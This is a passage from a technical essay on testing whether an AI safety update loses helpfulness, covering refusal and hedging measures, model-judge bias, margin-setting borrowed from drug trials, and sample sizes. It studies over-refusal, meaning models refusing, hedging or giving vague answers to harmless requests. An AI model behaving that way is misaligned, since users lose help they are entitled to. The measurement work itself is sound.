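The method of counting refusals also matters. Weidener and colleagues compared a program that searches for stock refusal phrases with a panel of three model judges on a sample of 150. The two methods agreed in 97.3% of cases, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the program missed. If an update replaced "I can't help with that" with polite deflection, a phrase counter might show an improvement even though the model was still refusing.

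### Partial refusals, hedging and useless answers

Suppose a user asks for help contesting a parking fine. The baseline model drafts a letter, while the updated model explains that procedures vary and suggests talking to a solicitor. Both responses count the same towards a refusal rate, because neither is a refusal. A refusal rate also doesn't show whether answers have become shorter or vaguer.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters. Three people graded 600 answers to harmless prompts for refusal, helpfulness, correctness and completeness, without knowing which training method had produced each answer. The models had been trained with ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples or with one of two methods designed to reduce over-refusal, ACTOR and GOAL. The last column is the remainder.

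| Training method | Refused | Useful | Neither refused nor useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.5% | 66.5% | 12.0% |
| ACTOR | 15.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| GOAL | 10.0% | 76.0% | 14.0% |

ACTOR cut refusals by 6.5 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but useful answers rose by only 3.5 points. Tracking refusals alone would have overstated the benefit almost twofold. A safety update could also make useful answers useless while leaving the refusal rate unchanged.

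Graded scales separate some of these cases. Weidener and colleagues use five levels: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no meaningful response. Partial compliance, where the answer hedges and leaves out something substantial, made up 15.8% of all answers in their study. A simple refusal rate would have counted all of these as help. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses one five-point scale for refusal and another for hedging. This is sensible because a model can answer in full and still bury the answer in caveats.

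Developers should check which kinds of answers a scale groups together. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the second of five levels covers hedging, omitting key details, and refusing the exact request while offering a safe alternative. An update could therefore move thousands of answers from mild hedging to polite refusal without changing the score. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes compliant answers that are helpful from those that are unhelpful, but counts both as desirable. That is reasonable in a study of over-refusal, but as a measure of helpfulness it would give full marks to a model whose answers were all compliant but unhelpful.

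### Task success and checklists

A program can check the model's response to some requests, for example by running the code it wrote or comparing its answer to an arithmetic problem with the correct one. Such checks are quick to run and don't depend on anyone's taste, but they test only part of what makes an answer good.

Measures of helpfulness can also disagree about whether anything got worse. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models turned 635 written business rules into workflows for call centres. A program checked whether the conditions in each workflow exactly matched the correct ones, and a model judge separately decided whether the workflow was valid. When Claude Opus 4.6 switched from writing the workflow directly to writing an outline for a compiler, exact matches fell from 87.2% to 83.0%,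 but the judge's score rose from 84.1% to 88.8%. A developer who allows a loss of up to 2 points would have failed the change on the first measure and might well have passed it on the second. The developer therefore has to choose between the measures before seeing the results.

Most everyday requests have no single right answer, so one option is to score responses against a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Zheng and colleagues built their checklists by collecting detailed answers from five models, splitting them into yes-or-no questions, merging duplicates and removing any items that could help someone do harm. This left about 18 items per request, and a model judge checked each one separately. If the baseline covers 15 items and the updated version covers 11, the score drops even though both versions answered. But long answers that touch on everything score well, and the checklist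 won't include anything that all five models left out.

### Blind side-by-side preference

In a blind side-by-side comparison, a grader sees answers to the same request from the old and new versions of the model, in random order and without labels, and picks the better one or calls a tie. This can catch faults that are hard to write into a checklist, such as a muddled structure or a condescending tone. The grader can also notice what one answer left out by comparing it with the other.

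The weakness of preference comparisons is that they measure how often one answer is better but not by how much. Suppose an update refuses 3% of requests and answers the rest exactly as before. The baseline wins at most 3% of comparisons and the rest are ties. If the update instead makes every answer slightly duller, the baseline might win 60%, although hardly anyone would be worse off.

Graders also tend to choose longer answers. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) used human votes for its benchmark, and in those votes people chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. This doesn't prove bias, because longer answers are often better. But an update could win votes by adding three sentences of warnings to every answer.

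### Recovery after the user explains

Some models help once the user explains an innocent purpose, so the developer can also measure coverage at the end of a conversation. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.4's coverage of the checklist rose from 31.4% to 65.4% when the user explained their purpose, but only to 42.8% when the user objected, rephrased the question or made small talk instead.

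Zheng and colleagues also calculate a recovery percentage, which is the gain in coverage after an explanation divided by the coverage when the user states the purpose at the outset. This would be a poor measure for a non-inferiority test, because an update could raise it just by making first answers worse. Of the 14 models, GPT-5-mini had the best first answers, at 37.6% coverage, and the lowest recovery, at 51.6%. GPT-OSS-120B had the worst first answers, at 10.5%, and the highest recovery, at 166.4%, but it ended with only 52.5% coverage, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5-mini. It is safer to compare coverage directly, both after the first answer and at the end.

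### Testing the evaluation before testing the update

Some trials that compare a new drug with an established one include a third group that takes a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an ineffective treatment. A developer can run a similar check with a positive control, a deliberately degraded version of the baseline model that must score measurably worse than the baseline in the evaluation.

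Suppose the baseline succeeds on 80% of requests and the non-inferiority margin is 2 points. If the developer replaces a random 5% of the baseline's answers with refusals, the success rate should fall by about 4 points. The evaluation should show a loss that is close to 4 points and clearly different from zero. If it shows a loss of only 2 points, the measure is missing half the loss. The degraded version should also fail the non-inferiority test, but that is weak evidence that the measure works, because almost any version fails if the sample is small enough.

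Deliberate damage used to test the evaluation should resemble what the update might do. A control that only adds refusals shows only that the evaluation can detect refusals, so the developer might also tell the baseline to omit a key detail from some answers, or send some requests to the fallback model. People should confirm that the degraded answers are worse. The damage should also be small, because an evaluation that detects a model failing half the time could still miss a 2-point loss.

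A real release can serve as an accidental positive control. Weidener and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed on only 6 of 703 matched attempts, three in each direction. This result is more believable because the benchmark did register a jump in refusals with Opus 4.7. Without that jump, the small difference could have meant that the benchmark was insensitive.

The developer should also run the baseline twice and compare the results. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If the two baseline runs disagree on 8% of requests, most of a 12% discordance rate between versions is probably noise. A large net difference between the two baseline runs suggests a fault in the setup, such as a search tool that changed between runs. A rerun can't replace the positive control, because a grader that passes every answer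 will show no difference between the runs.

Finally, the developer should check for scores near the floor or the ceiling. If the baseline solves only 3% of a set of hard tasks, the score can't fall by more than 3 points, and the updated model would have to lose two-thirds of the baseline's successes to reach a 2-point margin. Scores near the ceiling have room to fall, but the pass mark may be so low that noticeably worse answers still pass. It is better to raise the pass mark, for example by requiring an answer to cover every essential item on its checklist, than to remove the easy requests, which are common in everyday use.

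### Bias and inconsistency in model judges

Paying people to read thousands of answers is expensive, so developers often use a model judge, a language model that grades the answers of other models. Model judges are known to be biased towards the answer presented first, longer answers and answers from their own model family. Research reviewed by Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the bias towards the first answer is worst when two answers are close in quality. A model's answers before and after a modest update are usually that close.

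One simple precaution is to have the judge assess each pair twice, with the order swapped, and count a tie if the verdict changes. Another is to use a judge from a different company, as in Weidener and colleagues' study, where no judge graded a model from its own developer. To check for length bias, the developer can see whether the result holds among pairs of similar length. Style needs particular attention because safety training often changes it, and a judge that favours a careful tone may reward extra caveats that users find unhelpful.

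Judges are also inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. They also repeated each instruction unchanged to subtract the judges' ordinary noise. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The effect was largest when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, roughly three times the effect on the next most affected task. Yes-or-no questions are therefore a better starting point than ratings. Both versions of the model also need the same judge with the same instructions, which is another reason not to reuse old scores.

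A consistent judge may still miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that a judge monitoring AI agents that handled customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch, it reported no failures. Without separate human grades, a reported rate of zero puts no upper limit on the true failure rate.

### How judge errors shrink a loss

The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge marks as good, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it marks as bad. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the standard formula for the success rate that such a judge will report on average:

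reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, and the true success rate falls from 80% to 77%. The measured success rate is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 71.0% for the baseline and 0.85 × 0.77 + 0.15 × 0.23 = 68.9% for the updated version, so the true 3-point loss appears as 2.1 points. In general, if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both versions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This multiplier, called Youden's *J*, is 0.7 in this example.

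Testing more requests makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. Suppose the margin is 3 points, so that the update should fail, and the versions truly disagree on 12% of requests. If the judge's errors on the two answers are independent, the chance of a false pass at the 5% level is about 18% with 2,000 requests, roughly half with 10,000 and 97% with 50,000.

If the error rates are the same for both versions, the margin can simply be multiplied by *J*, which makes it 2.1 points. But an update can change the error rates. If the updated version's bad answers sound more careful, and specificity for that version drops to 75%, its score from the judge becomes 0.85 × 0.77 + 0.25 × 0.23 = 71.2%. This is slightly above the baseline's 71.0%, so the scores no longer show the loss.

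*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge scored it 12.7 points lower and another 11.5 points lower. Both judges graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's, and were especially poor at recognising Gemma's wrong answers. Two versions of one product will usually resemble each other more than Gemma and Qwen do, but a much smaller error would be enough to make a safety update pass when it should fail.

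### Correcting the judge with human grades

To find out how often the judge is wrong, people have to grade some of the same answers. The developer can then estimate sensitivity and specificity and reverse the formula, a method known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / *J*.

Dividing by *J* restores the size of the loss but also magnifies the uncertainty. The estimates of sensitivity and specificity add further uncertainty, which judging more answers can't remove. When Lee and colleagues applied the correction to win rates on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, the 95% intervals averaged between 18 and 27 points wide.

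A developer can reduce human grading by using one pair of judge error rates for both versions, but this assumes that the update didn't change those rates, and it may have. In Fiedler's biology example, *J* under one judge was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Correcting with shared error rates moved that judge's estimate from 12.7 points behind to 33 points behind, even further from the truth. Separate error rates gave an interval more than 100 points wide.

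Prediction-powered inference is usually a better choice. It starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to reduce their noise. For a comparison of two versions, the estimate is

human difference on the subsample + λ × (judge's difference on all requests − judge's difference on the subsample).

The analyst chooses the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ falls to about zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human grades. Fiedler found this method the most reliable of those tested, although it overstated Gemma's lead in the biology example.

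The table applies these methods to the earlier example, with a true loss of 3 points and a judge that is 85% accurate on both good and bad answers. The judge grades both versions' answers to 10,000 requests, and people grade the answers to a random 1,000 of those requests. The figures are approximate and assume that the judge's errors on the two answers to a request are independent.

| Method | Average estimate of the loss | Distance from the estimate to the one-sided 95% bound |
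|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 2.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Human grades alone | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.0 points | 1.6 points |

The 9,000 extra judged requests barely improve on the human grades. With a judge that is 95% accurate on both kinds of answer, the last figure would fall to about 1.3 points, the same improvement as having humans grade about 850 more requests. Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about single scores. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human grading alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

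The subsample should be drawn at random from the test requests. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports that a different calibration method gave an estimate 14 points too low when 30% of the human-graded answers were good, compared with about 51% in the test set. Human graders also make random errors, which shrink the measured loss just as a judge's do. Having several people grade each answer reduces this problem, and reporting how often they agree shows how much of it remains.

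### Choosing the primary measure

The primary measure is the one the developer commits in advance to using for the release decision. A good default for everyday helpfulness is the share of requests, weighted to match traffic, that get a usable answer. An answer is usable if it does what the user asked, includes the essential details and contains no serious error. Refusals, blocks and answers too vague or hedged to act on all count as failures. Programs can check the requests that have a definite answer, and human graders, with or without a model judge, can check the rest against short checklists.

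This measure puts different kinds of damage on one scale, and a developer can explain a 2-point loss on it to someone who has never heard of a benchmark. It misses answers that get worse but are still usable, so blind side-by-side preference is a useful supporting measure. A graded refusal scale helps show whether a loss comes from refusals or from hedging, and a recent over-refusal benchmark gives more detail on sensitive subjects. Coverage after an explanation shows how many refusals persist even then. Thumbs-up ratings and usage patterns can only be collected in a live trial.

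The developer should decide beforehand whether a bad result on a supporting measure can block the release, since requiring the update to pass several measures changes the chance of error. A good result on a supporting measure should not make up for failing the primary measure. The primary measure has to detect the positive control's loss of helpfulness before anyone scores the updated version. If it doesn't, the developer can still fix or replace it without knowing which choice would let the update pass.

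## Setting the largest acceptable loss

The examples so far have used a margin of 2 percentage points without justifying it. The margin is how much help users may lose before the loss matters, so a person has to choose it, not a statistical method. Drug regulators have the most practice at choosing such margins. Some of their method works for AI models, but some of it requires a placebo.

### How drug regulators set a margin

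The FDA describes two steps for setting the margin. The first is to estimate M1, the whole effect that the established drug has over a placebo. The margin can't be larger than M1, because a new drug that lost the whole effect would be no better than a placebo. The second step is to decide how much of that effect it would be acceptable to lose. This amount, M2, is usually smaller than M1 and becomes the margin. Choosing M2 is a clinical judgement, and ICH E9 likewise defines the margin as the largest clinically acceptable difference.

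One example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the established drug streptokinase had cut deaths by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the 95% interval was 2.1 points. The FDA used the more cautious figure, 2.1, as M1. It required any new drug of this kind to preserve at least half of that benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in deaths that large compared with streptokinase, and the FDA approved the drug.

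Preserving half of the effect is now usual in heart trials. In antibiotic trials, where the drugs have much larger effects, margins of 10 to 15 points are common. Feasibility also influences these conventions. The FDA acknowledges that preserving more than half might be clinically reasonable in large heart trials, but would usually make them too big to run. The European Medicines Agency's draft guideline, however, tells sponsors who can't run a large enough trial to admit this rather than adopt "an arbitrary achievable margin".

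M1 comes from old trials, so using it means assuming that the established drug still works as well as it did then. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption, and it was doubtful for streptokinase. Death rates in the placebo groups had been falling, which left fewer deaths for the drug to prevent. If streptokinase now prevented only one death per hundred patients, a new drug could lose that entire benefit and still pass a test with a margin of 1.05 points.

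### What carries over to AI models

A chatbot has no natural placebo. If the comparison is with having no chatbot, and every request then counts as a failure, a chatbot with an 80% success rate has an M1 (its full benefit over the placebo) of 80 points. Requiring an update to preserve half of that benefit would still allow a 40-point loss, which is too large to be a useful limit for people who already have the baseline model.

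M2 carries over much better. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) applies the non-inferiority test to replacing one prediction model with another. It recommends using knowledge of the field to choose a margin below which a difference has no practical importance. Doctors can draw on decades of trials and on what patients tell them, but chatbot developers have little comparable knowledge, so they have to justify a margin themselves.

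The constancy assumption is easier to check for models than for drugs. A developer that has kept an older version of its model can run it on this month's requests to see whether an earlier result still holds, but a drug company can rarely repeat an old placebo trial.

### Preserving part of the last release's gain

The method closest to the regulators' treats the release before the baseline as the placebo. Suppose the baseline raised the success rate from 74% to 80%, with a 95% interval of 4 to 8 points for the gain. Preserving half of the lower end gives a margin of 2 points. This is easy to explain to users, who keep at least half of the improvement they last received.

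The problem with this rule is that the margin depends on which earlier release the developer compares against. If the last release was minor and the interval for its gain includes zero, the rule gives no margin. If the developer uses a two-year-old model instead and finds a gain of at least 30 points, the rule allows a 15-point loss. The European Medicines Agency objects to the same reasoning for drugs, because a large effect over placebo does not make a large loss of efficacy acceptable. It therefore does not accept preserving a fraction of the effect as a clinical justification unless the sponsor also considers what losing the rest would mean for patients.

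### Staying below what users notice

Another approach is to find the smallest loss that users notice and set the margin below it. The developer could make the baseline slightly worse for groups of volunteers, for example by sending some of their requests to a weaker model. If ratings hold steady when the success rate falls by 1 or 2 points but drop when it falls by 3, the developer might choose a margin of 2 points.

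However, steady ratings at a 2-point loss may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect a change, and non-inferiority testing is supposed to prevent people from mistaking that for no change. A loss can also be large across all users but too small for one person to notice. Someone who sends ten requests a week to a product with an 80% success rate sees about two failures a week. A 2-point loss adds one more failure every five weeks, which hardly anyone would notice. Users also can't see some failures, such as an answer about two medicines that leaves out a dangerous interaction.

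For these reasons, it is better to set the margin below the smallest noticeable loss than equal to it. Similarly, the European Medicines Agency distinguishes the margin from the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest change that matters to patients, and expects a clinically irrelevant difference to be smaller than that.

### Pricing the loss against the harm prevented

A developer can try to weigh the harm a safety update prevents against the everyday helpfulness it loses. Suppose a product handles a million requests a day, and a new filter stops 50 seriously harmful answers a day. The developer judges that stopping one such answer is worth 200 extra failures on everyday requests. The filter then justifies at most 10,000 extra failures a day, or 1% of requests, so the margin should be at most 1 percentage point.

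This calculation addresses the right question, but the answer depends heavily on how many everyday failures it is worth accepting to stop one harmful answer, and nobody knows that number. The break-even loss is 0.1 points if the number is 20 and 10 points if it is 2,000, so a developer that wants a wide margin can choose a number that supports it. The count of harmful answers is also an unreliable measure of the harm prevented, because many of them would have led to no harm and some users will get the same information elsewhere.

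Regulators disagree about whether a safety advantage should widen the margin. The FDA lists fewer serious side effects among the reasons for choosing a wider one. The European Medicines Agency does not accept this reason while a trial is being planned, because the advantage is still an assumption. It wants the sponsor to demonstrate the advantage first and then weigh it against any loss of efficacy. The European rule is safer for model updates. Without it, a developer could justify a wide margin by the harm a filter was expected to prevent, even if the filter stops nothing. A developer that has measured the safety gain before testing helpfulness has a better case for using it to widen the margin.

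### Staying above the variation between reruns

Developers sometimes argue that a loss smaller than the model's own randomness can't matter. Suppose a developer runs the baseline twice on the same 1,000 requests, and on 8% of them one run succeeds and the other fails. By chance alone, the two success rates will differ by more than about 1.75 points one time in twenty. By this argument, no one could reasonably ask for a margin stricter than 2 points.

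This is the weakest of the four justifications. The 1.75 points would shrink to about 0.55 with 10,000 requests and grow to about 5.5 with 100. A developer could therefore get a wider margin by testing less, which restores the incentive that the non-inferiority test was meant to remove. Switching to a less consistent judge would also widen the margin, even though users would receive the same answers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues had models rate the coherence of summaries twice under identical instructions, Claude Haiku gave the same rating both times in 99.8% of cases and GLM-5.2 in only 67.0%.

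If the largest acceptable loss is smaller than the variation between reruns, the developer needs a larger test, because random variation averages out over many requests and a real loss does not.

The developer should give the most weight to what users notice and what the update prevents, because both concern the consequences of a loss. Each sets a ceiling on the acceptable loss, and the developer should stay under the lower one, which is 1 point in these examples. The last release's gain is a useful check. If a 1-point loss would cancel that whole gain for users, the developer should have a good reason for allowing it.

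### Absolute and relative margins

All the margins so far have been absolute, meaning they limit the change in percentage points. A relative margin limits the change as a proportion of the starting rate. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), a study that alters models' internal activity to change how often they take unsafe actions, allowed every model a drop of at most five percentage points in accuracy on ordinary tool use. At that limit, a model that starts at 90% accuracy would lose one in eighteen of its successes, while a model that starts at 20% would lose one in four.

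The difference is largest for rare outcomes. If the baseline refuses 0.1% of benign requests, a margin of 1 percentage point lets the rate rise to 1.1%, eleven times the baseline.

| Over-refusal rate of the baseline | Limit with a 1-point margin | Limit if the rate may double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.01% (101 times the baseline) | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% (11 times) | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2% (2 times) | 2% |
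| 10% | 11% (1.1 times) | 20% |

A developer that chooses a relative margin must also specify whether it applies to the success rate or the failure rate. If the success rate falls from 80% to 78%, successes fall by 2.5% but failures rise by 10%. If over-refusals rise from 0.1% to 1.1% of requests, they become 11 times as common, but the share of requests that the model accepts falls by only about 1%. When a type of failure is rare, the margin should therefore apply to the failure rate.

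Drug regulators often prefer relative margins for rare events because relative effects tend to be more stable over time. After streptokinase, the FDA switched to relative risk for drugs of this type. In past trials, the next established drug, alteplase, cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 of the risk on placebo. The new drug, tenecteplase, had to preserve half of that reduction, so its risk could be at most 0.89 of the placebo risk. Dividing 0.89 by 0.78 gave a limit of 1.14 for the risk on tenecteplase relative to alteplase. The trial's upper bound for this ratio was 1.104, so the drug passed.

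The argument from stability matters less for a developer, who can measure the baseline again. Users find an unnecessary refusal about equally annoying whether refusals used to be rare or common, which favours an absolute margin for the overall success rate. But extra refusals are rarely spread evenly across topics. Health makes up about a tenth of ChatGPT conversations in the Rutgers data, so if every extra refusal fell on health, a 1-point rise overall would mean refusing an additional one in ten health requests. A separate, much tighter limit on over-refusal guards against this.

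A developer can set the largest acceptable loss by choosing an acceptable multiple of the baseline refusal rate and converting it to an absolute margin before the test. If the model refused 10 in 10,000 benign requests before the update and the developer will accept a doubling, the margin is 10 more refusals per 10,000, or 0.1 percentage points. When refusals are extremely rare, allowing only a doubling may be stricter than anyone needs, so the rule could allow a doubling or 5 more refusals per 10,000, whichever is larger.

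Testing the ratio is awkward when the counts are small. In 5,000 requests, a baseline with a 0.1% refusal rate could easily refuse 2 or 9 instead of the expected 5. At 0.01%, it will probably refuse none, leaving no ratio to calculate. Testing the absolute difference avoids this problem, although such a tight margin still needs a very large test.

### Fixing the margin before the results

If a developer chooses the margin after seeing the results, the test no longer limits false passes to 5%. For an update with a true loss of 3 points, tested on 500 requests with a discordance rate of 12%, a margin fixed in advance at 3 points gives a 5% chance of a false pass. That chance rises to about 16% if the developer would stretch the margin to 4 points after a disappointing result, and to about 36% if it would stretch to 5. This can happen even to an honest developer, because there are reasonable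 arguments for 3, 4 and 5 points, and the one that permits the release will look more convincing once the result is known.

Before their main experiment, Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded the main outcome, the method of estimating it and the rule for declaring an effect. They report that, about seventy minutes after saving the first full set of results, they added several more rules, including accuracy thresholds for deciding whether each of the four tasks could be used to tell good judges from bad ones. The relevant accuracies were already visible when they set two of the four thresholds, so they report them only as descriptive checks.

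Another of Bellibatlu and colleagues' rules shows how a threshold set late can favour the researchers who set it. They excluded any judge that agreed with itself less than 90% of the time on a task, a figure they chose after a pilot went wrong. Rewording the instructions reduced agreement on the coherence task by 18.1 points with the rule and 15.8 points without it. They point out that the rule favours their own headline result. Their overall conclusions hold either way, but readers can know this only because the paper also reports the analysis without the rule.

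The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after a trial because it is hard to show convincingly that the data did not influence the choice. The FDA allows a little flexibility. If a trial was supposed to rule out losing 50% of the established drug's effect and only rules out losing 52%, the FDA may still accept it, since the new drug clearly works. That reasoning depends on having M1 as a second limit. A developer has no M1, so if it narrowly misses its margin, it should call the result a failure and test more requests under a new plan, also written in advance.

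To record the decision, the developer writes down the margin, the scale, the significance level and the reason for the choice, and saves the file somewhere with a reliable timestamp. The developer may base these choices on baseline data, such as the current refusal rate, but not on the updated version's results.

### Reporting the tightest margin the data support

A researcher can also avoid choosing a margin and report the smallest one that the update would have passed. For a non-inferiority test at the 5% level, this is

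tightest margin = observed loss + 1.645 × standard error.

Suppose the updated version scores 0.5 percentage points lower than the original on 2,000 requests, and the two versions get different results on 12% of them. The standard error is about 0.77 points, so with a one-sided 95% confidence bound, the smallest limit on acceptable loss that the update could meet is about 1.8 points.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* uses the two-sided version of this method. Emilio Ferrara altered the internal computation of language models and asked them whether anything had changed. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored 0.07 points higher than that, and the data ruled out an advantage of more than 0.15 points. Ferrara reports the 0.15-point limit because it doesn't depend on a margin chosen by the researcher.

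A company that uses the updated model to draft marketing copy might accept the 1.8-point margin in the example, while a clinic that uses it to summarise patient records might insist on 1 point. The tightest margin is also larger when the test is small. With 100 requests, the same discordance rate and no observed difference, it would be 5.7 points.

But the figure doesn't show whether the loss is acceptable, and somebody still has to decide whether to release the update. The European Medicines Agency wants conclusions to rest on the margin fixed in advance. It regards drawing them from the observed interval as running a series of tests with ever smaller margins, and warns that this can increase false positives when a trial goes on to test further outcomes. Readers may also mistake the bound for the estimated loss. In the example, the best estimate is 0.5 points, and 1.8 is the largest loss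 that the data leave plausible at this level of confidence.

The best practice is to publish both the margin fixed in advance and the tightest margin the results support. The developer uses the first to decide whether to release the update, and everyone else can use the second to see how much loss the test ruled out.

### Whether any loss is acceptable

People who pay for a product can reasonably object to the idea of an acceptable loss. They did not ask for the update, and a margin may let the developer ship a crude filter when a little more work would have produced one that let harmless requests through.

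A literal rule against any loss is unworkable, though. Setting the margin to zero turns the non-inferiority test into a test of whether the update improves helpfulness. An update with no effect on helpfulness would pass only 5% of the time, however many requests the developer tested. Forbidding worse results on any single request would be even stricter. If two runs of the baseline disagree on 8% of requests, the baseline would break that rule when compared with itself. The objection is still a good reason to set a small margin and to ask the developer to show that it tried to avoid the loss.

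Some safety gains may justify a large loss of helpfulness. The re-released Fable 5 scored roughly 10 points lower than its June version on Mercor's software engineering benchmark. If its new filter prevented serious cyberattacks, that loss could have been acceptable. Evaluators who weighed the loss against the harm prevented might even have set the margin at 12 points, and the update might then have passed.

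But widening the margin would be the wrong way to permit such a release. Customers who read that an update is "non-inferior" will assume that it is about as helpful as before, and few will check the margin. It would be more honest to keep the ordinary margin, report that the update failed to meet it, and release the update anyway with a public explanation of what users are losing and why. The European Medicines Agency likewise has a rule against widening a margin for an expected advantage.

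### Who should set the figure

The developer usually sets the margin, but a wide margin can leave users with a less helpful model. The team responsible for the release has the most to gain from a pass, so it should not choose the margin alone.

A party being tested may argue for a larger acceptable loss, as happened in the drug industry. Commenting on the FDA's 2010 draft guidance, EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical industry statisticians, argued that a sponsor should only have to meet M1. It called M2 subjective and said that sponsors and regulators often make the choice without understanding it well. This criticism is fair and applies equally to model updates. But in the reteplase trial, dropping M2 would have doubled the permitted rise in deaths, from 1.05 points to 2.1.

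Where clinical evidence is limited, the European Medicines Agency recommends consulting experts or patient representatives about what difference matters. A developer could similarly consult a panel of users. The question would need to be concrete, such as whether they would accept one more failed request in every hundred if the update stopped a stated number of dangerous answers. Large business customers can also negotiate a margin in their contracts, but people on consumer plans can't.

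Users shouldn't be the only ones to decide the margin, meaning the largest acceptable loss of helpfulness. Much of the benefit of a safety update goes to people who may never use the product, such as the targets of a scam or a cyberattack, and a panel of users alone would probably set the margin too small. It would be sensible for someone outside the release team to set it after hearing from users and from people who study the harms in question. The developer should then publish the margin and the reasons for it before the test. This would improve on current practice, since Singh's audit of compressed models found no margins declared in advance.

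## How many requests the test needs

Once the developer has fixed the margin, they can calculate how many requests to test from the margin, the true loss they expect and the discordance rate (how often only one of the two versions succeeds on a request). The discordance rate varies so much between updates that the developer has to measure it.

### Losses, gains and the variance of the net loss

A paired comparison puts each request in one of four cells. In the first worked example, each version succeeded on 400 of 500 requests, and the cells were:

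| | Updated version succeeds | Updated version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline succeeds** | 370 | 30 (lost) |
| **Baseline fails** | 30 (gained) | 70 |

As before, *b* is the number of requests lost, *c* the number gained and *n* the number tested. The observed net loss is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, which is zero here. To find how far this figure typically strays from the true loss, score each request 1 if the update lost it, −1 if the update gained it and 0 if the versions agree. The net loss is the average score. Squaring the scores turns every disagreement into a 1, so the average squared score is the discordance rate. The variance of a single score is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

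variance = discordance rate − (net loss)².

The last term hardly matters. With 12% discordance and a 2-point loss, it is 0.0004, compared with 0.12 for the discordance rate. Without it, the standard error of the net loss is √(discordance rate / *n*).

When the two versions agree on a request, the standard error does not depend on whether they both succeed or both fail. If both failed on 370 requests and both succeeded on 70, instead of the reverse, each version would succeed on 20% of requests instead of 80%, but the standard error would still be 1.55 points. A test made up of hard requests therefore needs no more of them than a test made up of easy ones, unless the versions disagree more often on the hard requests.

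Pairing greatly reduces the number of requests needed. If each version answered its own random sample, as in a live trial, the variance would be 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. At 80% that is 0.32, so each version would have to answer 2.7 times as many requests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

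Standard calculators can also give too small a number. A common shortcut is to take the sample size from an unpaired calculator and reduce it to allow for the correlation between the two models. In an example that needed 1,028 questions, Kotawala got 515 from three of the five tools and formulas tried. Calculating the number directly from the discordance rate avoids this mistake.

### The sample-size formula

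An update passes the non-inferiority test at the 5% level if the observed loss plus 1.645 standard errors is less than the margin. Four times out of five, the observed loss will be no more than 0.842 standard errors above the true loss. For 80% power, the gap between the margin and the true loss therefore has to be 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors:

margin − true loss = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(discordance rate / *n*).

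Solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × discordance rate / (margin − true loss)².

With 12% discordance, a 2-point margin and no true loss, the test needs 6.18 × 0.12 / 0.02², or about 1,855 requests. The table gives the number for other margins and true losses at the same discordance rate.

| Margin | No true loss | True loss of 0.5 points | True loss of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,420 | 29,700 | No number is enough |
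| 2 points | 1,855 | 3,300 | 7,420 |
| 3 points | 825 | 1,190 | 1,855 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of requests the test needs. If people grade every answer and spend five minutes on each, grading takes about 310 hours for a 2-point margin and about 1,240 hours for a 1-point margin.

The losses from earlier safety updates are a better basis for choosing the number of requests than an assumption of no true loss. Assuming no loss gives the smallest number, 1,855, but a test of that size will pass an update that really loses half a point only 59% of the time.

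Stricter error limits also require more requests. Under the regulators' 2.5% limit on false passes, 1.960 replaces 1.645 and the number rises from 1,855 to 2,355. For 90% power at the 5% level, 1.282 replaces 0.842 and the number is about 2,570.

Inaccurate grading increases the number of requests far more. With the earlier model judge, which correctly grades 85% of good answers and 85% of bad ones, the 2-point margin has to shrink to 1.4 points. If the judge's errors on the two versions are independent, they also create disagreements that raise the discordance rate from 12% to about 31%, and the test then needs about 9,900 requests.

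### Sample sizes from compressed models

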